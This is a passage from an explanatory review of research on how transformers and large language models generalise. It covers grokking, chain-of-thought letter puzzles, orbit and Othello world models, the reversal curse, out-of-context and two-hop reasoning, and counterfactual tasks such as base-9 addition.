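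If the compression argument is right, the ratio of combinations to single facts should matter more than the amount of data, because only the ratio changes how much storage the network saves by learning the rule instead of memorising. When Wang and colleagues raised the ratio from 7.2 to 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding more entities at a fixed ratio made no such difference. So the argument does apply to real networks, provided that memorising the data would take enough storage.

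#### Why the rule does not reach every fact

To find out why the network never combined the remaining 5% of facts, the researchers copied internal values from one input into its processing of another and checked whether its answer changed. They found that the lower layers look up the first fact, producing "Michelle", and the upper layers look up the second. Information only moves from lower layers to upper ones, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step. During training, they learned copies only of the facts used in that step, and the remaining 5% never were.

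The network therefore had the facts and a general procedure for combining facts, but it could not apply the procedure to those facts. The most compact solution to the training task did not include what the new task needed.

In a similar task, comparison, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities and had to identify which of two entities had the higher value for an attribute. It again learned the rule only through grokking, but this time the rule also worked for facts that had never appeared in a training comparison. The network looked up both values in the same layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact.

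These two results make it look unsafe to generalise about what transformers can do, since the same kind of network passed one test and failed another that seems no harder. They also suggest a remedy. When Wang and colleagues made different layers share weights, so that both steps could use one stored copy of the facts, the network got better at composing the set-aside facts.

The study is evidence that information isn't always more flexible in a prompt than in the weights. In a harder version of the comparison task, answering required finding links among thousands of other facts. A grokked transformer got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models in early 2024, had the facts in their prompts and scored between 11% and 37% (guessing would give 33%). Those scores are poor evidence about today's reasoning models, but the grokked transformer's score shows that long training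 can integrate facts that a prompt only lists.

### Written working on letter puzzles

If the model writes "Michelle" before looking up her birth year, it should also avoid the problem of layers, because the name then passes through the network again from the first layer. Researchers call such written steps chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that has learned to write such steps can do so for new problems.

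Their puzzles use two operations on short strings of letters. "Rotate" is the ROT13 cipher, which turns A into N and N into A, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end. If told to rotate and then shift PLUM, a network should write the intermediate step CYHZ and then the answer YHZC. The researchers trained networks with between 62,000 and 3 billion weights on these puzzles, then changed one thing at a time.

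When they changed the combination of operations, the networks scored as follows:

| Combinations in training | Combination in the test | Intermediate step right | Answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate–shift, shift–rotate, shift–shift | Rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–rotate, rotate–shift, shift–rotate | Shift–shift | 100% | 0.01% |
| Rotate–shift | Shift–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| Shift–rotate | Rotate–shift | 0% | 100% |

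When asked to rotate PLUM twice, a network following this pattern correctly writes CYHZ but then shifts it instead of rotating it again, because in training a shift often followed a rotation and another rotation never did. Even the 0.01% of answers that are correct are coincidences, since for a string such as ANAN, rotating twice gives the same answer as rotating and shifting. Only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%.

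The perfect scores in the last two rows are accidental too. A network trained only to rotate and then shift still does that when told to shift and then rotate. It gets the right answer despite the wrong working because the order of these two operations doesn't matter. Order did matter when Zhao and colleagues added a third operation, reversing the string, and networks trained on shift–reverse got nothing right on reverse–shift.

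This is good evidence that fluent working can come from a memorised template. But the training data did little to encourage the networks to learn anything else. Two operations make only four ordered pairs, and a network that has seen three of them can fit its training data perfectly without learning that each instruction names a separate operation. In another experiment, networks quickly learned an unseen kind of puzzle after fine-tuning on about 0.015% of it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar problems. It could also mean that the networks had already learned most of what they needed to solve the new puzzles, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations.

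Some of the other zeros are less informative. In the most extreme test, a network trained only on rotations has to carry out shifts, but nothing in its training data indicates what the symbol for "shift" means, so a person who had seen only the same data could not do it either.

#### New letters, lengths and formats

The tests with new strings, which Zhao and colleagues call elements, also need careful interpretation. Exact matches fell from 100% to zero both when the test strings contained familiar letters in new orders and when they contained new letters. A network can't reliably rotate an unfamiliar letter, because to the network it is an arbitrary symbol with no place in an alphabet. Shifting works the same way for any symbols, so a failure to shift new letters is better evidence that a network has not learned the operation in general. A network trained on strings of letters from A to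 M shifted NNNQ to AACE instead of NNQN.

Length had just as strong an effect. Networks trained on four-letter strings solved every four-letter puzzle but none with two, three, five or six letters. They tended to add or drop letters to make their answers four letters long. Networks trained only on two-step puzzles also failed on puzzles with one or three steps. Scores on new lengths improved when the researchers packed the training text so that its effective length varied, which suggests that the fixed length of the examples caused part of the problem.

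In the format test, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced symbols in the prompt. Accuracy fell steadily as they changed more symbols. Insertions lowered it the most, and changes to the string or the named operations lowered it more than changes elsewhere.

Zhao and colleagues support their account with a theorem. It states that, with high probability, a model's expected error on a test is at most

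training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*),

where *B* is the largest possible error on one example, *n* is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and Δ measures how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, from 0 to 1. The bound does rise with the distance. But it is only an upper limit, so it can't show that error must rise. If the test and training examples do not overlap at all, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, which is twice the worst error possible. A perfect adder and a network that had memorised a table would both satisfy it.

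### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

The letter puzzles don't show whether a network trained on much more varied data would learn the rule behind that data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the paths of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. For solar systems it had not seen, it predicted where each planet would go next with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

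Johannes Kepler could also predict planetary positions, using his observation that orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Newton's law also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer had learned something like Newton's law.

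#### The inductive-bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit several. If a network has learned Newtonian mechanics, then when it learns something new from a few examples, it should prefer rules based on masses, positions and velocities. The researchers' test, an inductive-bias probe, works as follows:

1. Make a small dataset in which each output depends only on the true state of the system. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
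2. Fine-tune a copy of the trained network on this dataset.
3. Record what the copy predicts for inputs outside the dataset.
4. Repeat this with many datasets, and check whether inputs with similar states consistently receive similar predictions.

Individual predictions in step 3 don't have to be correct, because several rules may fit a small dataset. The probe tests only for the pattern across datasets. With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the orbit network did poorly, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

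Vafa and colleagues then tested directly for the force law. They fine-tuned the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. On a set of 10,000 systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. The program returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance.

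A light planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass, which the formula requires. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system, so that only the distance still varied. They also ran the search on a very simple method that had access to the true state, and it recovered Newton's law in all five samples, which shows that the test was passable. But the search program returns a formula no matter how bad the predictions are, so the five strange "laws" may only reflect five sets of errors, and I would not read them as evidence that the network holds five theories.

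#### What next-move prediction leaves out

The same study suggests why accurate prediction might not produce a general model of the system. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the moves of 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which the order of moves determines the position. For a move sequence *x*, let φ(*x*) be the resulting board. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned copies of the network on a few labelled sequences, and measured two things about the predictions *m*(*x*):

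- respecting state: how often *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when φ(*x*) = φ(*y*);
- distinguishing state: how often *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*y*) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*y*).

They rescaled both so that 0 means uninformative and 1 means perfect. The transformer's preferred moves were legal 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained network was especially likely to confuse two boards when both allowed the same next moves. Training rewarded it for predicting moves, and distinguishing such boards would have helped little with that. This resembles the failure of latent learning, because the differences between those boards were irrelevant to the training task.

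Still, the Othello training helped with new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to say which colour had more pieces, it got 95.6% right, compared with 75.4% for one with no Othello training. A network can therefore carry a good deal of useful information into a new task even if it fails a strict test for the underlying structure.

#### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues set up the training. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and nothing in the tokens indicated which ones stood for neighbouring positions. Even after training, its token representations gave only a rough map of space, and a network without a good map can't calculate distances or a force that depends on them.

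Liu and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on ordinary numbers instead of tokens, and added noise to the earlier positions so that the networks learned to handle errors in their own predictions. They then varied how many earlier positions a network could use. When a network could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its internal values almost perfectly (*R*² of 0.998) and the force less accurately (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less accurately. They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

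So a transformer can represent the force, and the original result doesn't prove otherwise. But the network became Newtonian only when the researchers restricted it to two positions, which they chose because Newton's equations need no more. When it could use more positions, the network fitted ellipses and predicted more accurately, so training for prediction favoured the Keplerian solution. Liu and colleagues also used a simpler problem, with a single planet and a sun of fixed mass. They did not run the inductive-bias probe, and even if a researcher can read the force from a network's internal values, the network may not use it in a new task.

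### From small networks to large ones

All these networks are small by commercial standards, and each was trained on a single narrow subject. A large model trained on most of the web might learn differently, and the evidence on this is mixed.

Increasing a network's size alone seems to change little. In Zhao and colleagues' letter puzzles, networks with 3 billion weights failed in the same ways as networks with fewer than 100,000. Wang and colleagues found that larger networks needed fewer training steps but were no better at combining the set-aside facts. They also cite earlier work in which large language models often failed to combine two facts they had learned, and this gap did not shrink as the models grew.

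Some of the failures also appeared in models with broad pretraining. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two publicly available models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on their puzzles. Both then scored 100% on familiar combinations of operations, but on new combinations of the same operations LLaMA scored 8.5% and Qwen 0.01%. The fine-tuning was heavy, at 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, and may have taught the models a rigid template that they would not otherwise have used. The result is therefore better evidence about narrow fine-tuning than about what the models learned in pretraining.

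Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) without fine-tuning them. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the sun but referred to the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data. This experiment is closer to testing whether models can use a known concept without its usual label, but it covered only five solar systems, and the models had to produce hundreds of numbers in one answer.

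The best reason to doubt that the small experiments represent large models is the variety of the data, which most of these comparisons of size leave unchanged. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested the effect of variety in image-recognition networks. It found that accuracy fell by between 27% and 95% on unseen combinations of familiar features, and that more data of the same kind was not enough to fix this. The networks handled new combinations better when the researchers increased the number of different concepts but kept the dataset the same size.

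Language and planning experiments also suggest that more varied training data helps models generalize. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that models solved more unfamiliar maps when their training data included several solutions to each map. Lampinen and colleagues found that their reinforcement-learning agent needed many mazes to benefit from retrieval. With 100 mazes instead of 3,072, it did badly on the objects that had never been destinations.

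Broad data might also hide a failure without removing it. The web contains many statements, in many contexts, both that Plato taught Aristotle and that Aristotle was taught by Plato, so a large model can answer a question in either direction without latent learning. An obscure fact may appear only once, in one direction, and the model would then have no examples of the other direction to rely on. To test this in a large model, a researcher needs to know every place a fact appears in the training data, and the simplest way to ensure that is to invent the fact.

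## Experiments that teach existing models new facts

Researchers can invent a fact, such as the name of a film director who does not exist, and be confident that no model has been trained on it. They can then fine-tune a large, capable model on the fact, check that the model can repeat it, and ask for something that the fact implies but no training example states. They have less control than when they train a network from scratch, because they don't know what else the model has learned, but they can test a model with broad knowledge of language and the world.

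A model does out-of-context reasoning when it answers a multi-step question without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that immediately replies "Camilo José Cela" presumably retrieved her birth year, 1989, without writing it down, and then the winner. Evans concedes that we often can't be sure a model hasn't memorised the answer, which is the main reason experiments use invented facts.

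Researchers usually compare fine-tuning a model on new facts with putting the same facts in its prompt, where the model can attend directly to the relevant sentence. If the model can repeat the facts after fine-tuning but can use them only when they are in its prompt, as in the latent learning experiments, the problem is in applying what it has learned.

### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came first, and for another 30 the description did. The training data described a third group of 30 in both orders, to help the model learn that such sentences can be turned round. Every fact appeared in at least 30 different wordings. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, then answered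 new questions about the first two groups:

| Order in training | Same direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Names are easier to reproduce exactly than descriptions, which partly explains the gap between 50.0% and 96.7%.

Because a model could have learned a little about the reverse direction without producing the right answer, Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training data. In one run of the largest model, the average log-probabilities were −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, so each typically had a probability of about 3 in 100,000. None of the 12 fine-tuned models tested showed a significant difference. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and enlarging the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 examples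 did not help. But the models could reverse a statement of this kind when it was in the prompt.

Berglund and colleagues tentatively suggest that each training update is "myopic". The penalty for a name-first sentence depends on how well the model predicts the description from the name, so the update changes what the model predicts after the name. The penalty doesn't depend on what the model predicts after the description, so the update need not change that, even though a later question may depend on it. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, but the researchers know of no human effect this stark.

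The researchers also tested GPT-4 with questions about real people. It could name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities 79% of the time. When given those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name Tom Cruise when asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

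This is weaker evidence than the results with invented names, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text, and GPT-4 may have learned to withhold information about private individuals. Llama models without that kind of training showed the same pattern, so withholding can't be the whole explanation. The Tom Cruise example has since become well known, so a correct answer from a current model would not be very informative.

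Some language models have this problem less than others. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama got 0%. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several such training methods on four reversal benchmarks. Reversal worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the item that the later question would ask for. The models' internal values also suggested that they had stored each direction as a separate entry. A model can therefore pass a reversal test without having a single representation of the fact that works in both directions.

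### Inferring that City 50337 is Paris

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, gave models a task that looks much harder than reversing a sentence. They replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with codes such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 5,045 examples per city that gave only its distance and direction from places with ordinary names. In one example, City 50337 was 16,900 km from Sydney. A single distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, so locating it takes several distances.

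No training example said that City 50337 was Paris or even that it was in France. The researchers used only reference cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model could not guess the city from its neighbours, and added noise to the distances. When asked for the city's real name, with no examples in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning, GPT-3.5 answered correctly 56% of the time on average. When asked to choose the local food from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57%.

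Treutlein and colleagues call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, because the model has to infer something hidden from many separate examples. They tested it with five tasks:

| Task | What the training examples gave | What the model had to infer | GPT-3.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions | The city behind a code | Correct 56% of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | Each function's definition | Success on most simple functions, trouble with more complex ones |
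| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin was | Low accuracy, but a detectable lean towards the right bias |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each variable | 80% probability on the right value |
| Mixture of functions | Results from two functions with no names | Which two functions they were | Poor, but better than the baseline |

The coin task shows how much evidence training can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models rarely stated the bias correctly, but in 22 of 24 cases the researchers could identify the coin a model had trained on by the probabilities it gave to the two answers.

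Even the successes were uneven. When GPT-3.5 predicted distances from the coded cities to new ones, it was off by an average of 283 km for faraway cities but did worse on nearby ones. If it could reliably use the fact that City 50337 was Paris, the distance to a nearby city should have been easy to predict. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances shorter than any in its training data.

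GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both were tested on, so 56% is a poor estimate of what current models can do. The comparison can't show that size was the reason, because OpenAI does not disclose how the two models differ.

### Combining two separate facts

Naming a typical food of City 50337 takes two steps, from the code to the country and from the country to the food. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) studied two-step reasoning directly in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and asked models where Russ's spouse was born. Hay is called the bridge entity because it links the two facts.

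Researchers fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on individual facts that formed pairs. For 450 pairs of facts, the training data also included a question that required both facts and its answer, both with and without written steps, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The researchers tested the models on the other 243 pairs. All four had learned the individual facts and usually answered the combined questions correctly when they could write out the steps, but without written steps they did no better than chance.

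Balesni and colleagues then varied where the two facts came from:

| Source of the facts | Accuracy without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from pretraining | About 20% |

In the last condition, they taught Llama 3 8B facts about invented people, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who had created her favorite language. The model already knew from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala. It knew only about 65% of the pretraining facts that these questions required, so it could not have scored much above 65%. Its score of 20% is good evidence that it could combine facts internally, because no document could have linked an invented person to the answer.

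The result for facts in the same document is weaker evidence, because when "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" appear together, a model can learn that "Russ" makes "Showing" more likely without using Hay as the link between them.

#### The problem with the bridge

In Wang and colleagues' small transformers, the second fact had to be available in a later layer than the first. Balesni and colleagues tested whether this requirement explained the failure in Llama by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones. If layer order were the only problem, even a random arrangement would put about half the pairs in the right order, and this training should have fixed the rest, but accuracy stayed at chance. Rewarding the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its calculation did not help either.

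They suggest that the model stores the bridge entity in a form that suits only one of its two roles. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it what to do when it receives "Hay" as an input. Within a single pass through the network, the model has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two forms may not match. If the model writes "Hay" down first, this problem goes away because the word goes back in as an ordinary input.

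Zhang and Chen (2026) provide evidence for this explanation in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They trained networks from scratch and tested them on questions whose bridge entity had never appeared in a two-step training question. A standard transformer and a looped transformer, which runs its calculation through the same layers more than once, both answered almost none of them correctly. They then built a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second loop in the form of an input token. Two of its three versions were almost perfect when trained only on the answers. When the networks were trained on every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell, even though they could still recall both facts. The mismatch is therefore probably only part of the problem.

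#### Where two-hop reasoning stands

Recent models combine natural facts much better. Ryan Greenblatt built a new set of questions for the blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026). One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Without writing out any reasoning, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% of two-step questions and 7% of three-step questions correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% and 34%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

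These scores come from very large models. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models during ordinary pretraining by asking a simple question about birth years that required identifying an intermediate person. Only transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The same models almost never failed when the question took one step. The ability seems to grow with scale, but it appears late and is fragile at first. Greenblatt's questions use facts that models have known since pretraining, so they don't show whether a current model could combine two newly taught facts.

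### The same facts in training and in the prompt

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a dataset with putting all or a large part of the same dataset in the prompt.

When Berglund and colleagues' data on fictitious celebrities was in the prompt, the model was nearly perfect at reversals, but after fine-tuning on the data it scored close to zero. Guessing among the test's four candidate names would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model did worse because it always chose names that had come after descriptions in training, whichever description it was given. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects a bias towards familiar outputs, in addition to any missing link between the description and the name.

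The gap was smaller in other tests. Some used invented words, as in "femp are more dangerous than glon", so that the model couldn't rely on knowledge from pretraining. Putting the data in the prompt still worked better for reversing these comparisons, but by a smaller margin, perhaps because nonsense words are hard to keep track of in a long prompt. The model's accuracy with the data in its prompt also fell when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense.

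In a larger dataset, the researchers took real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the content words with nonsense, so that "dogs are mammals" might become "gruds are abmes". On this dataset, fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Associations with other facts may have helped the model find the answer, as they did in the latent learning benchmark. Putting the facts in the prompt still worked better overall, but neither method did well on categories with only one fact in the data.

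Treutlein and colleagues had found the opposite. With up to 200 of their training examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities, the coins' biases or the hidden variables. The kind of task probably explains most of the difference. A model only has to find and rearrange a sentence in the prompt to reverse it, but it has to combine many numbers to locate a city from noisy distances, and the researchers did not let it write out any working. Fine-tuning can spread that calculation over thousands of updates. The researchers also made no special effort to improve the prompts, and in early tests GPT-4 did better with them than GPT-3.5.

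### Changes to training that help

Since models can draw many inferences from facts in a prompt, one remedy is to have them write out these inferences before training and add them to the data. Lampinen and colleagues tried this in two ways. In one, a model rewrote each sentence and stated its reverse. In the other, it received the whole dataset and wrote out what each document implied in combination with the rest. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset raised accuracy on the celebrity reversals from near zero to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. On the animal and object facts, it often did better than putting the facts in the prompt.

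The added sentences spell out inferences from facts already in the training data, so the model doesn't have to make those inferences itself. A model trained on "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is Daphne Barrington" can name the director without reversing a sentence. The improvement is useful in practice, but it is poor evidence that the model can apply facts more flexibly.

The amount of added text also matters. In one experiment in *SPA* (2026), training on five synthetic texts for each of 200 passages gave 58.2% accuracy on questions about the passages. Accuracy was higher with 27 texts per passage, and the researchers also tested up to 3,200.

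Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, used a simpler method. They trained models on every text forwards and backwards, keeping the words within names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models were far better at reversals than standard models trained with the same amount of computation. They note that a larger web corpus alone would not solve the problem, because most facts are rare and many will appear in only one order.

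#### Teaching a model to recall

Adding data requires someone to anticipate which inferences will matter. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, instead trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to search its own memory when it receives a question:

1. They fine-tuned it on the new facts.
2. They gave it examples of useful working, in which a stronger model recalled related facts, questioned itself and checked possible answers.
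3. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, leaving the model to find working that led to them.

On questions that required combining two facts, the model trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as one with the entire dataset in its prompt. It did about as well again on a second dataset, whose facts it had learned through ordinary fine-tuning but never practised recalling. A model trained on added inferences from the first dataset showed no measurable benefit on the second. So reinforcement learning taught a procedure that worked on new facts, while the added inferences mostly taught particular answers.

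Pure reversals remained difficult. To avoid the bias against names the model had never been trained to output, the researchers also trained it to produce random names from the dataset. It still could not go directly from a description to a name, but it could suggest a name, recall that person's description in the trained direction and compare it with the one given. With this method it performed well above chance, but it often checked its suggestions badly and did much worse than when the facts were in the prompt. The reversal curse therefore still affects at least one fairly recent reasoning model, although written reasoning can partly overcome it.

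Other work suggests that models don't learn this kind of recall automatically when they learn to reason. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that preventing reasoning models from writing out their reasoning lowered their scores on factual questions by an average of 6.9%. Adding "think step by step" to the prompt raised their scores by 0.8%. If the models already reasoned about facts as well as they could, the prompt should not have produced even this small gain. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improves factual recall even when models answer without written reasoning, so some gains may come from better access to single facts. Chaudhry and colleagues accounted for this by also training the comparison models with reinforcement learning, but without written reasoning.

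There is also evidence that skill in combining facts can transfer. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), models trained on fictional worlds described with simple templates improved at real-world questions that required several facts. The fictional worlds contained no facts that could have helped with these questions, so the models must have learned something about how to combine facts.

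### Why City 50337 succeeds where a reversal fails

A model can work out from distances that a code refers to Paris, but it can't reverse a sentence about a film director. One difference is the training data. GPT-3.5 trained on thousands of distances for each city, and a single location accounts for all of them, so learning the location is an efficient way to predict them. Thirty wordings of "Daphne Barrington is the director" express one arbitrary fact, with no simpler pattern behind them. This may explain why the model learns that the code refers to Paris, but it doesn't explain why the model can't use the fact about Barrington in reverse.

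The direction of recall is a better explanation. The prompt contains the city's code both when the model learns distances and when it answers "What country is City 50337 in?", so the model never has to produce the code. In the reversal test, it has to produce a name that only came before the description in training. GPT-3 produced new names 96.7% of the time when its training data put the description first, so new names are not a problem in themselves.

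Another explanation is that the model already has the concept it needs, and fine-tuning only has to connect a new label to it. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 could answer questions about Paris's country, food and distance from other cities. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) supports this account with an experiment on steering vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers added to a model's internal values. The researchers kept the model's weights unchanged and trained one vector, which they added only where the code name appeared. This was enough to reproduce the effect in several tasks, including the locations and the functions. The researchers suggest that the vector pushes the model towards general representations it already has.

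In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues similarly trained only the representations of new tokens, using statements such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then tested whether the model could infer *a* < *c*. Performance depended on the complexity of the task, so learning a good representation of a token does not guarantee that a model can make every inference that follows from it.

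Balesni and colleagues' results help separate two explanations, direction and familiarity. Their models failed to get from Russ to Hay to Showing even though both steps follow the trained direction, so direction can't explain every failure. The models got some answers right when Scala, which they already knew a lot about, replaced the invented bridge, so familiarity with the bridge matters too. But familiarity doesn't explain why GPT-3 could produce new names in one direction and not the other. The two explanations seem to cover different failures. City 50337 avoids both problems because its questions start from the code and lead to a city the model already knows.

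The function task is not a clear counterexample, although the models could find an input from an output and identify the random name of a given function. Treutlein and colleagues point out that these were simple functions, not arbitrary links between new entities, and that the models already knew how to invert functions. Once a model has connected "rkadzu" to adding 14, it can subtract 14 to find the input. To identify a function's name, a model that has the candidates in its prompt can check each one in the trained direction.

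A sharper test would be to ask the model that identified City 50337 for the code number of Paris, with no candidates in the prompt. If direction is the obstacle, the model should fail, even if it can reliably name Paris when given the code. Researchers could test the other explanation by teaching a model about an invented city, including its location and local dish, and then training it on distances from a coded place at the same location. If the model needs a concept from pretraining, it should predict the distances well but fail to name the dish.

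## Tests that change the rules of familiar tasks

The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10 and 100 in base 9. The method is the same in both, and only the base changes. You add the digits in each column, and if the total reaches the base, you subtract the base, write down what is left and carry 1. In base 10, the right-hand column comes to 9, which is less than the base, so you write 9, and the left-hand column comes to 8. In base 9, a total of 9 reaches the base, so you write 0 and carry 1. The left-hand column then comes to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100.

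Researchers can use counterfactual tasks such as base-9 addition to test a commercial model without knowing exactly what it was trained on, because the answer it is most likely to have memorised is now wrong. A model with a general procedure for addition should do about as well in either base, while one that has memorised sums or learned a procedure specific to base 10 should do worse in base 9. Armstrong's reversed sentence was a test of this kind, but it used a single example and did not check whether GPT-3 had registered the change.

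### Eleven altered tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known study of this kind, altered 11 tasks and tested four models, including GPT-4. In one task, the models had to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. In another, they had to name notes from well-known tunes in an unusual key. The programming tasks used ThonPy, an invented language that is the same as Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0.

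A model might fail such a task only because it has ignored the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check to each task, which was an easier question that also depended on the changed rule. For addition, they asked which number comes next in the new base. These are some of GPT-4's scores when the prompt told it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Ordinary version | Changed version | Comprehension check |
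|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out a program's output | Lists start at 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Giving objects' coordinates | Compass turned by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
| Drawing an object with code | Upside down | 86.0% | 51.0% | 99.0% |
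| Placing fingers for guitar chords | Lowest string retuned | 42.5% | 25.8% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually passed the check that it understood the instruction, so misreading can explain only a small part of most of these drops. They seem to depend more on how common the altered rule is. When GPT-4 answered without written steps, it got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in base 11 and 23.4% in base 9. Bases 9 and 11 are closer to base 10 than 8 and 16 are, so distance from base 10 can't explain the difference.

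Some of what GPT-4 had learned still carried over, since it did better than chance on most altered tasks. The models that did best on an ordinary task also usually did best on the altered one. There was a similar correlation within tasks, as the kinds of chord GPT-4 handled well in standard tuning were generally the ones it handled best in other tunings. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite. Models sometimes did better under the altered rules. Google's PaLM-2, for example, placed objects correctly 84% of the time with an ordinary compass and 95% with north and south swapped, perhaps because some plotting software measures downwards from the top of the screen.

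GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 fell only from 98.2% to 83.4% as the numbers grew from two digits to four, while in base 9 it fell from 38.6% to 14.6%. A procedure that works well only in base 10 explains this better than their suggestion that GPT-4 had memorised the base-10 answers. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for the training text to have listed most of them.

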